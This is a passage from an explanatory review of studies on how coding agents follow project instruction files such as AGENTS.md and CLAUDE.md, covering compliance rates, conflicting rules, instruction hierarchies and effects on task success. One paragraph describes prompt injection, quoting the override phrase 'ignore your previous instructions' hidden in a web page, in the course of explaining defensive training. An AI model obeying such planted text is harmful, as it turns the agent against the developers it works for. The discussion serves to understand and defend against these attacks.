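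McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it while analyzing the data, so it needs independent replication. It appeared in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. The type of function may explain part of the drop, because an agent may write pages first and small components later, but it can't explain all of it, since compliance also fell among components alone. On the analytics page, it fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward. Compliance stayed high throughout for pages and layouts.

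The cause is unknown. The rule may lose influence as more code separates it from the function being written, or the model may copy its own earlier functions that lack the marker. Repeating the rule would address the first problem but might not overcome the second.

A rule that applies to every function gives an agent many chances to fail. McMillan reports that 756 of the 1,150 main sessions contained at least one omission. The two small tasks, which usually needed only one function, account for nearly all of the 394 sessions without one. His figures imply that at most 16 of the 690 sessions on larger tasks, which averaged about 16 functions each, had every marker in place. A team that needs the marker everywhere would have to add it with a program.

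Each of these sessions ran from a single request with no further messages from a developer, so they don't show what happens over a long conversation. Kutomanov cites a study by Gamage of an agent running on Mistral Large 3 with behavioral rules in its system prompt. The agent's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while its compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. These figures come from one model, but they suggest that a long session may affect compliance with some kinds of rules much more than others.

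Models also become less accurate when one request contains many items to process. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that accuracy fell slightly at 20 to 100 items, such as film reviews to classify, and collapsed at larger numbers. As in McMillan's task, the model has to repeat one operation many times, though the items aren't rules.

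### Why long files and long lists give different results

McMillan's length result doesn't contradict the tests with many rules, because they measured different things. He varied the amount of text around one rule and scored only that rule, while Jaroslawicz, Eliav and Vasileva varied the number of rules that applied to one answer and scored all of them. An agent given a 500-line file can follow each rule as reliably as it would in a shorter file and still break at least one rule more often, because the longer file contains more rules. McMillan's padding resembled ordinary project instructions, but he didn't check whether the agent followed them.

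Measured compliance also depends on whether rules are scored separately or together. Suppose an agent follows each rule 64% of the time, about the rate McMillan found. If one rule applies, 64% of its functions comply, but if three apply and compliance with each is independent, only 26% satisfy all three (0.64^3), even though the rate for each rule is unchanged. A maintainer who checks only the first rule would see no effect from adding the other two.

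The number of demanding rules that apply to the same edit is therefore a better warning sign than the instruction file's length. Two hundred lines of directory descriptions and rarely used commands may barely reduce compliance, while fifteen style rules for every function could be too many. The experiments don't show how many rules a coding agent can reliably follow, because the tests with many rules used essays and reports, and McMillan's coding test used only one rule.

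### System prompts from working agents

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, used instructions that people had written for real agents. They collected system prompts from 50 agents, including Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and combined each with about 20 user requests. After filtering, they had 707 test cases averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. Programs checked some rules, GPT-4o judged others, and some checks used both.

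The best model, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of the rules. No model followed every rule in more than 27.2% of cases, and above 6,000 words that figure was close to zero for all models. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The longest prompts also contained more complicated tasks, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

These results again show the risk of multiplying averages. If o1-mini had a 59.8% chance of following each of 11.9 independent rules, it would follow them all in about 0.2% of cases, but it did so in 26.9%. Its failures must have been concentrated in the harder cases, although the number of applicable rules also varied because the researchers didn't count a rule when its condition never arose.

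Conditional rules were much harder to follow than plain ones. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of rules stated directly but only 35.1% of those that applied under some condition, such as adding a keyword if the output exceeded 100 words. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had failed to follow and removed the conditions. The models then followed more than 30% of them, so in those cases they had probably failed to recognize that the rule applied. Instruction files contain many conditional rules. For example, an agent can follow "when you change the schema, add a migration" only if it notices that it has changed the schema.

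### Rules that go against the model's defaults

A compliance rate can also be high because the model would have done the same thing without the rule. McMillan avoided this problem by choosing a comment that no model adds on its own, but most real rules overlap to some degree with what the model does by default.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases on a larger scale in *Harness-IF*. They tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, three times each, for 2,160 runs. Each task involved several requests and came with 25 to 35 rules, placed where a real agent would find them, including the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. They scored only the rules that the agent had a chance to follow, usually about 17 per run.

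They also identified against-default rules, which ask for something the model would not usually do unprompted. For many rules, they ran nine models on tasks without the rule. They labeled a rule if at least five of the nine models behaved the same way. Most labels for the remaining rules came from earlier human curation. About half of the scored opportunities involved against-default rules.

| Model | All rules | Against-default rules |
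|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 (lowest overall) | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models scored lower on against-default rules than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This understates the difference, because the combined score includes the against-default rules. When the two groups are separated, the models average about 72% on against-default rules and 84% on the rest. Even Opus 4.7, the best model, broke two or three rules in a typical run.

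This result is consistent with other research. Zhang, Lei and colleagues built a benchmark called Inverse IFEval from instructions that conflict with habits models learn in training, and found that models often struggle to follow them. This is a problem for anyone maintaining an instruction file, because the rules most worth writing are those that change what the agent does, and the agent follows them less reliably.

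Harness-IF's main weakness is its scoring. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and programs alone decided the rest. In an earlier check that used a slightly different voting procedure, the model's verdicts matched human ones 69.0% of the time. When Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with another model, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of 116 verdicts, which is little better than chance given how common each verdict was.

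The gap between the two kinds of rules also appears without the judge, however. Among the 5,013 verdicts that programs decided alone, all 12 models did worse on against-default rules, by an average of 13.1 points. Those verdicts cover a different mix of rules, so the larger gap doesn't show that using the judge halved the measured gap.

The overall percentages are less reliable, and Huang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between models. They also chose the 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly because the first models they tried performed differently on them. An agent in an ordinary project, with easier rules or fewer of them, could score well above 86%.

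## What agents do when rules conflict

When two rules conflict, even an agent that tries to follow every rule has to break one. The clearest case is a direct contradiction. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a study of common mistakes in these files, gives an example from inkline, a library of interface components. One line of inkline's AGENTS.md puts components in `packages/ui/components`, and another tells the agent to create new ones in `packages/components`.

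Other rules clash only in certain situations. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes two such rules from a project using Microsoft's .NET framework. One required a `using` declaration for every object of type IDisposable, so that the program releases the object automatically when it has finished with it. The other banned releasing an HttpClient, an object that sends web requests, if it came from a shared factory. An HttpClient is also IDisposable, so the rules conflicted only for HttpClients from the factory. After a code review revealed the conflict, the team narrowed the first rule.

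Two files can also describe the same practice differently. An agent that loads only one of them never encounters the conflict, but if a project's developers use agents that load different files, those agents will handle the practice differently.

### Differences between files

Shanto and colleagues split 1,000 repositories into two halves by popularity. They report that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files had more than one format, compared with 21.6% of the less popular ones. That would be about 194 repositories, but the study counts 231 with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so the percentages probably refer to all the repositories in each half. If so, about 55% of the repositories with instruction files had more than one format.

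When a project has instruction files in two formats, there may still be only one set of rules, because one file often just points to the other. To see how often separate files disagree, Shanto and colleagues matched sections on the same topic and had two people compare 386 pairs. In 126 pairs the guidance was the same in different words, and in 198 it was different but compatible. The remaining 62 pairs (16.1%) diverged, meaning that an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, one section might use `pnpm install` and the other `npm install`.

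The annotators found no contradictions, which they defined as instructions that an agent can't follow at the same time. By this strict definition, the two install commands don't contradict each other, because an agent could in principle run both. Some of the 62 divergent pairs may be harmless, because half of all the pairs covered different directories or components, which can have different practices.

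However, 16.1% is the share of section pairs that diverge, and a project can have many pairs. If five pairs each had an independent 16.1% chance of diverging, the chance that at least one diverged would be 58% (1 − 0.839^5). The real figure is probably lower, because divergent sections are likely to cluster in projects that neglect one of their files.

Such differences are easy to miss. When a repository had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the two files covered nearly the same topics, with a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap in their headings was only 0.27. A developer who changes a command under "Running tests" in one file may not notice that the other still has the old command under "Test commands".

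### Prettier or Biome

Dawarich, an application that records a user's location history, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in its top-level directory. AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with `npx prettier --check app/javascript`. CLAUDE.md requires a different formatter, Biome, for JavaScript and CSS, run with `npx @biomejs/biome check --write`. Shanto and colleagues didn't run any agents on the project, but the tools' loading rules indicate what would happen.

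Suppose one developer uses Codex and another uses Claude Code in a repository where AGENTS.md calls for Prettier with `--check` and CLAUDE.md calls for Biome with `--write`. Codex loads AGENTS.md, so it runs Prettier, which lists badly formatted files without changing them. Codex would probably then fix the ones it had edited. Claude Code finds CLAUDE.md and by default ignores AGENTS.md, so it runs Biome, which rewrites the files itself.

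Neither agent sees a conflict, and each can follow its own instructions. But if the two formatters' settings differ, Claude Code may reformat code that Codex has just formatted, and Codex may later change it back. Reviewers would then have to separate the substantive changes from the formatting changes.

GitHub Copilot supports both files, so its model may receive both commands in one context. The two lines therefore conflict for Copilot, whereas for Codex and Claude Code they are a coordination problem. GitHub gives no order of precedence between the files, so the model could run one formatter, run both, or look for a configuration file to find out which one the project uses.

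### Contradictions within a file

dos Santos and colleagues looked for contradictions inside single files. In January 2026 they collected one instruction file from each of 100 popular projects, 39 of them AGENTS.md and 61 CLAUDE.md. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, search for four kinds of problem, including conflicting instructions. The model flagged conflicts in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them.

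The 12 false alarms show that contradictions are hard to identify, even for a model whose only task is to find them. There could also be more than 16 contradictions, because the researcher checked only what the model had flagged. Shanto and colleagues found no contradictions, but they compared sections from different files, so the two results don't conflict.

Long files were more likely to contain conflicts. According to the study's figures, 13 of the 42 files with at least 200 lines had confirmed conflicts (31%), compared with 3 of the 58 shorter files (5%). One likely reason is that the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A file with 20 rules has 190 pairs that could conflict, and a file with 39, the median at the end of Chakrabarti's histories, has 741. Long files may also have had more edits by people who didn't reread the rest.

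McMillan found that the length of an instruction file didn't make an agent less likely to follow a single rule. Length may still matter, because a real 500-line file is more likely than a short one to contain another rule that contradicts the first.

### The instruction hierarchy

When an agent's context contains two conflicting rules, the model has to choose between them. Claude Code puts its instruction files in a fixed order, but a later file doesn't cancel an earlier one. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", but gives no measurements with this guidance.

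Vendors define an order of precedence for instructions from different sources. As of early 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes these levels as fixed labels that the model learns in training. Tool output, including web pages and any source code the agent opens, has no authority of its own.

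Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this training method, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-priority instructions that were compatible with higher-priority ones and ignore them otherwise. A major purpose was to protect against attackers, who can hide a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page. A model that treats the page as information should not obey that line.

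Later training has improved on this. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on a new set of conflicts, which raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Models still vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool.

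Many of those tests involve deliberate attempts to make a model break a restriction, which is a different problem from an untidy CLAUDE.md. The hierarchy also can't settle most conflicts between instruction files. Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex both put the personal file and the project file into the same user message. The developer's typed request is also a user message, so all three have the same role, and a model that ranks instructions by role has no basis for choosing between them.

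One possible solution is to give each instruction its own priority. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 853 tasks in which conflicting instructions were numbered to show which one to follow. In the coding tasks, a model wrote a short program under 12 style rules, such as two-space or four-space indentation, with up to 12 priority levels. The model passed only if the program worked and followed all the rules, about six per task, that no higher-priority rule overruled.

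The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. On the coding tasks, accuracy fell as priority levels and conflicts were added, even though the number of rules to follow stayed the same. The drop from the easiest version, which had no conflicts, to the hardest was between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The overruled rules therefore made the tasks harder, even though the models only had to ignore them.

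These models date from early 2026, and a model failed the whole task if it broke any of the six rules. Few projects have ten conflicts over the style of one function, but real instruction files lack the numbers that indicated which rule to follow in the test.

### Conflicts between a file and the code

A rule can also conflict with the code that the agent reads, either because the rule has gone stale or because the code never followed it. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of architectural statements in instruction files, almost one in five rules was already broken on the day someone wrote it, usually by older code. One rule banned importing a certain library in business code that already imported it in 107 places. A new colleague would probably ask about that, but an agent working alone has to decide whether to follow the rule or the existing code.

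In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents usually followed the file. The researchers attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. If they are right, the training that protects an agent from a malicious web page also makes it give less weight to the code it is working on.

The explanation fits the results. Claude Code followed the file even in sessions where it reported the conflict, so failing to notice the conflict wasn't the cause. The notice Claude Code puts before CLAUDE.md, which says the file's instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", can't be the main reason either, because Codex has no such notice and followed the file slightly more often (93.9%, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code).

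However, Xu and Wu didn't test the explanation directly. They always delivered the conventions as instructions and the code as tool output, so they can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording. An agent might prefer an explicit command like "Report warnings with `print()`" to a convention that existing code only implies, wherever the command appeared. Moving the same line into an ordinary file that the agent opens during the task would help separate the two effects.

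Once a sentence in the personal file gave the code precedence, agents mostly followed it, so they can apply a stated order of precedence to one kind of conflict. This is consistent with the low scores on Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where the model had to compare the priorities of several overlapping rules at once.

### Which source agents follow

Huang and colleagues ran a pilot study of rule conflicts alongside Harness-IF, their test of how often coding agents follow rules. They wrote four pairs of mutually exclusive style rules and put the two rules in each pair in different places, such as the system prompt and the project file. They then swapped the rules and ran the same task again in a new session, to balance out any preference an agent had for one rule's content. The pilot had 916 runs with nine models, and 889 gave a clear result.

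For each model, the researchers ranked five places by how often the agent followed the rule there. They also estimated a strength *s* for each place from all the runs together. The chance that an agent follows the rule in place *i* over the one in place *j* is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The project file has a strength of 0.65 and skill descriptions have −1.29. The difference is 1.94, which gives an 87% chance that the agent follows the project file when the two conflict. The table shows the same calculation for the other places.

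| Place of the rule | Average rank (1 is highest) | Chance that the agent follows a conflicting rule in the project file |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | – |
| System prompt | 2.22 | 52% |
| User's request | 2.22 | 51% |
| Tool description | 3.78 | 76% |
| Skill description | 4.56 | 87% |

In these runs, the system prompt, project file and user's request had equal priority, above the other sources of instructions. This result fits neither a strict hierarchy, which would have put the system prompt above the user's request, nor a tendency to follow the latest instruction, which would have put the request first. A typed request overrode a standing rule in CLAUDE.md only about half the time, less often than a developer might expect.

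A pooled figure of about 50% doesn't show whether each model chose at random or some consistently favored the request and others the project file. When Huang and colleagues analyzed the models separately, only six of the nine showed the same overall order, with the three leading places ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions last. They describe the order as a general tendency, not a fixed hierarchy.

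The test was also small and artificial. Four pairs of style rules can't represent conflicts over security or architecture, and the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were already old when the study appeared in July 2026. There is stronger evidence that skills and tools rank low than for any order among the top three. Their low rank suggests that a project's own rule will usually override a conflicting rule in the description of a skill installed from a registry.

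Agents can follow the rules in skill descriptions well when nothing contradicts them, even though those rules rank last in a conflict. In the main Harness-IF test, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The rules in the two places differed, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison.

### A contradiction that made no difference

McMillan's experiment seems to show that a conflict has no effect. The CLAUDE.md contained an instruction to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. In some sessions he added an AGENTS.md with the instruction "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies". He imported this file into CLAUDE.md because Claude Code didn't yet read AGENTS.md by itself.

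In a comparison covering 2,044 functions, the agent added the marker to 63.7% of functions when the contradicting instruction was absent and 64.1% when it was present. A Bayesian analysis favored no effect by about nineteen to one, which is fairly strong evidence, though only for this pair of rules and this model.

But the result covers only one of the two rules. The rules were mutually exclusive, so every function with the marker broke AGENTS.md's ban on comments. The agent therefore violated that ban in at least 64.1% of functions, and a maintainer who cared about it would have considered the same sessions a serious failure.

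The marker rule was also the stronger of the two. It was specific, used the word "MUST" and came with a reason, an internal audit system. The other rule was general advice about keeping functions readable and didn't mention the marker, so the agent could reasonably have treated the marker as an exception to it. McMillan suggests that a contradicting rule with wording closer to the original might have a measurable effect. A rule like "Do not add `// @tracked`" would be a harder test, and so would a choice between Prettier and Biome, where neither rule is an exception to the other.

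The experiment also had limited ability to detect other kinds of harm. Even without a conflict, the agent left out the marker more than a third of the time, and McMillan measured whether the marker was present, not whether the agent hesitated or reasoned for longer. In a few sessions with two Opus models, he also combined the contradiction with a different file layout and rule position. Compliance rose by 2.8 points with one model and fell by 0.8 with the other, but neither change was statistically significant.

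The null result therefore applies to a specific, justified rule paired with a vague objection. Huang and colleagues' pilot used directly opposite rules and swapped their positions, and a rule's position clearly affected whether the agent followed it.

### Erratic behavior and wasted reasoning

Conflicting instructions may cause problems besides a broken rule. OpenAI warns that they can make GPT-6 Astra pause early. Dos Santos and colleagues expect contradictions to make results unstable, so that small changes in a prompt lead to different behavior. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers give measurements of these effects.

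Xu and Wu's data contain some evidence of erratic behavior. Codex ran twice on each of the 40 projects without the added sentence, and the 20 runs in which it rewrote existing code came from 12 projects. It must therefore have rewritten the code both times in eight projects and only once in the other four. In those four, Codex received the same files and request both times but removed at least 20 lines of existing code in only one run.

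The evidence on reasoning is less direct. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% at the high setting. The Claude models, with reasoning turned off, worked through each conflict in their visible answers before writing any code. Models evidently need to reason to resolve many conflicts at once. But these results don't show how much extra reasoning one contradiction in a CLAUDE.md would cause. Measuring that would require running the same task with and without the contradiction.

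### Contradictions in vendors' own prompts

The vendors' system prompts have had similar problems. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analyzed the February 2026 prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. He divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and looked for pairs of blocks that interfered with each other. He found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions and 13 cases where the same rule was repeated in slightly different words.

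All four contradictions involved TodoWrite, the agent's tool for keeping a task list. One part of the prompt told the model to use it "VERY frequently", while the instructions for saving changes and opening pull requests told it never to. Mason counts these as contradictions because a model saving changes has to break one of the instructions. They could also be a general rule and an unlabeled exception, like the two .NET rules. Adding "except when committing" to the first instruction would resolve the conflict.

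A conflict in Gemini CLI's prompt is harder to explain that way. One instruction required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limited output to fewer than three lines and banned routine narration of tool use. An agent that needs several tools for a task can't satisfy both. Codex's prompt was much shorter and had fewer problems, none in the most serious category.

Mason studied only the text of the prompts and didn't test whether the contradictions changed what the agents did. He labeled the 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt himself, and no second person checked them. Language models produced the other findings, and in an October 2026 correction he acknowledged that he had no record of checking each one. The prompts have since changed, and Anthropic has cut most of Claude Code's prompt for its newer models.

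Mason also found no complete instructions in any of the three prompts for what the model should do when system instructions, configuration files and user messages conflict. This affects project maintainers, who normally don't see the vendor's prompt. A team that added "explain each command before you run it" to its GEMINI.md would have repeated one of Google's instructions and contradicted another.

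## Whether instruction files improve task success

An agent's compliance rate doesn't show whether an instruction file helped it do its job, because an agent can follow every rule in the file and still fail to fix a bug, or fix the bug while ignoring half the file. Researchers therefore have to measure task success separately.

Researchers usually measure task success with hidden tests. The agent receives the code and a description of a bug or a new feature, and when it finishes, the researchers run tests that it never saw. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from real GitHub issues.

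*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed an issue in Django, a Python web framework. Its patch passed the full test suite, so SWE-bench scores the run as a complete success. But the patch broke a project rule by checking a true-or-false value with `assertTrue`, when Django's contributor documentation requires `assertIs`.

### Three studies side by side

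Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added instruction files. SWE-bench Lite draws on popular projects that have no such files, so on those tasks the researchers compared agents' performance with no file and with a file the agent had generated. On the new tasks, they also tested the developers' own files.

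*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use by having Codex recreate 124 small merged pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on three Python projects: the package manager pdm, the cloud library firebase-admin-python and the compiler opshin. The agents had either no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or wiki pages they could open on demand. With three repeats of each task, there were 288 scored runs.

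| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones | 124 pull requests, each at most 100 lines and 5 files | 17 for Codex, 15 of them also for Claude Code |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 |
| Compared with no file | Generated file; developers' file (new tasks only) | Developers' file | Developers' file; wiki pages |
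| Change in success | Generated: −0.5 points (SWE-bench Lite), −1.8 (new tasks); developers': +2.4 | Not measured | Developers' file: +2.2 points (Claude Code), −2.0 (Codex) |
| Change in cost or time | Cost +20% and +23% (generated), +19% (developers') | Median time −29%, median output tokens −17% | No consistent change |
| Uncertainty | Changes in success not statistically significant; cost increases significant | Both changes significant | Would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time |

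### Success rates with and without a file

The averages in the first column combine four agents, which did not all respond in the same way.

| Tasks | File | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% |
| New tasks | None | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
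| New tasks | Generated | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| New tasks | Developers' | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

On the 138 new tasks, an agent solved about three more on average with the developers' file than with no file. With a generated file, it solved two or three fewer than with no file. Even a reliable gain wouldn't prove that the rules were good advice, since random rules helped as much as expert ones in Zhang's experiment.

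The largest changes for single agents were about 8 points, a drop for Sonnet 4.5 with generated files and a gain for Qwen3-30B-Coder with the developers' files. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and on the new tasks each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points. If the two rates were independent, Sonnet's 8-point drop would have a standard error of about 5.6 points (√(3.8² + 4.1²)), and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly 15% of comparisons. A paired comparison would be somewhat more sensitive, because the conditions use the same tasks.

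In the abstract of the February 2026 version, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that instruction files "tend to *reduce* task success rates". In their workshop abstract they wrote "no improvement" instead, and in the latest version they call both effects marginal and not statistically significant.

In Khatri's comparison, AGENTS.md changed each agent's pass count by one run. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without a file and 25 with AGENTS.md, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without a file and 29 with AGENTS.md. With the wiki pages, Claude Code passed 25 and Codex passed 27.

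An experiment with so few tasks can't rule out a useful effect. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true 30-percentage-point difference only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. Those limits are probably so narrow because most of the tasks either always passed or always failed, whatever the agent had read. On four tasks of intermediate difficulty for Codex, it passed 7 of 12 runs without a file and 5 of 12 with AGENTS.md.

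### When a file could supply something missing

An instruction file can turn a failure into a success only if the agent failed because it lacked something the file contains. Khatri looked for such cases among near misses, where an agent failed one to four of the hidden tests. One Firebase task required the library to refresh a login token ahead of time, but the agent made it retry after a failure. In an opshin task, the agent learned the relevant rule from the code but implemented the check incorrectly. Neither failure happened because the agent lacked a fact about the project.

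Khatri reran these two tasks on both agents, for 36 runs in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code always failed the opshin task. It passed the Firebase task in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with AGENTS.md, and none of three with the wiki pages. The text did not appear to help, but three attempts per setup are too few to show that it did harm.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated instruction files helped somewhat when agents had no other documentation. They generated the files as before, then deleted the rest of each repository's documentation, including its example code. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. The generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that generated files normally repeat what an agent can already find in the documentation.

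The null results may not carry over to private codebases, because all of Gloaguen's and Khatri's tasks came from public Python projects. Many private codebases have little documentation, and their build commands and internal tools don't appear in any model's training data. The new tasks in Gloaguen's study also had unusually clear descriptions, because a language model wrote them from the original pull requests. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. That gain was far larger than the gain from any instruction file, and the clear descriptions may have left the files with less to add.

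Putting more kinds of information in a file doesn't reliably help either. For *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries using only an AGENTS.md file. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, such as descriptions of functions and instructions for testing. With GPT-5.4, 12.99% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests, and with Gemma 4 none did. Files with all five kinds of content were not reliably better than files with fewer. But rebuilding a library from a file is an unusual task, and the researchers did not test agents without a file.

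### More testing and more exploration

The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study acted on the instruction files, so poor compliance can't explain why success didn't improve. In logs of their tool calls, agents with a file ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files than agents without one. When the file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it.

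Codebase overviews were less useful than their popularity suggests. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B-Coder generated. To measure how quickly agents reached the relevant code, the researchers counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the original developers had changed. The instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number. For GPT-5.1 mini it rose, partly because the agent spent steps searching for instruction files and rereading them when their text was already in its context.

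On the new tasks, the developers' files raised the average cost per task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out what to do. The researchers suggest the files' additional requirements make tasks harder. This is plausible, though more reasoning could also mean the agent was checking its work more carefully.

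Removing the testing section from generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost per task by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. File length had no clear relation to cost or success.

In a real project, the additional tests might catch faults that the hidden tests miss. On the new tasks, the hidden tests exercised only 75% of the changed code on average. The study can't show how often the additional tests caught such faults, because faults that the hidden tests miss don't affect the score.

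### Why cost rose in one study and fell in another

Lulla and colleagues found that Codex finished sooner with an AGENTS.md file. The median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the mean from 163 to 130. The median number of tokens the model wrote fell from 2,925 to 2,440.

The two studies disagree partly because Gloaguen and colleagues reported dollars and steps, while Lulla and colleagues reported seconds and tokens. In Lulla and colleagues' data, median input tokens rose by 3.4%, from 116,609 to 120,587, so a typical run used slightly more input and produced less output. Mean input fell by 9.7%, which suggests that the runs with the most input tokens shrank. They didn't convert tokens into money, and cached input usually costs much less than output, so the price could have changed by a different amount than either token count.

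The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference in results, because Gloaguen's agents took more steps with an instruction file, and more steps normally take more time. The choice of vendor doesn't explain it either. Both studies ran Codex, Gloaguen's with GPT-5.2 and the other with the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex, and GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage increase in cost of Gloaguen's four models.

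A more likely explanation is that the files contained different instructions. An instruction to test more can lengthen a run, while a warning about a slow command can shorten it, as in Khatri's opshin tasks. The project's AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text. The average session took 2,689 seconds without the file and 2,066 seconds with it in the prompt.

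That result is based on five tasks, wasn't statistically significant, and came from an analysis Khatri hadn't planned. Codex's times didn't change, and Claude Code took longer with a file on the Firebase tasks. Still, the result fits with Zhenylenko's test, in which rules that encouraged agents to do less also made them cheaper to run.

The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues limited theirs to changes of at most 100 lines, and chose projects whose AGENTS.md described the architecture and conventions. The original changes in Gloaguen's new tasks averaged 119 lines, and the largest had 1,973. On a small change, finding the right place to edit may take up much of the run, so a good description of the project could save a larger share of the time. Nobody has tested this by running both sets of tasks with both sets of files.

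Khatri offers two other explanations. The first is that a task can be informative for one agent and too easy or too hard for another, so studies of different agents may reach different conclusions. This was true of about 40% of the tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, which is a good reason to choose tasks separately for each agent. But it can't reconcile the two earlier studies on task success, because Lulla and colleagues never measured it. The second is that adding a file changes token counts by making the prompt longer. That would account for more input tokens, but not for less output or a shorter run.

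The largest gap in Lulla's study is that it didn't test whether the agent's code worked. The researchers inspected the results of 50 tasks and confirmed only that the agent had made substantial, relevant changes. An agent might finish sooner because it found the right file immediately, which would be a real gain in efficiency, or because it skipped a check that would have exposed a bug.

### Conventions that the tests don't check

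Many rules in instruction files don't affect whether the code works. A team may want a changelog entry, a particular naming style or a certain kind of error message, but a patch without them will pass the same tests. A benchmark scored by tests will therefore show no benefit from the file, even if it had exactly the effect the team wanted.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Precedent or Intent?* with tasks that have two acceptable solutions. They asked agents to add an endpoint, an address from which other programs can request data, to a small web service. In one task, the endpoint could return an ID as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted both. All the existing endpoints used one form, but the team's rule called for the other.

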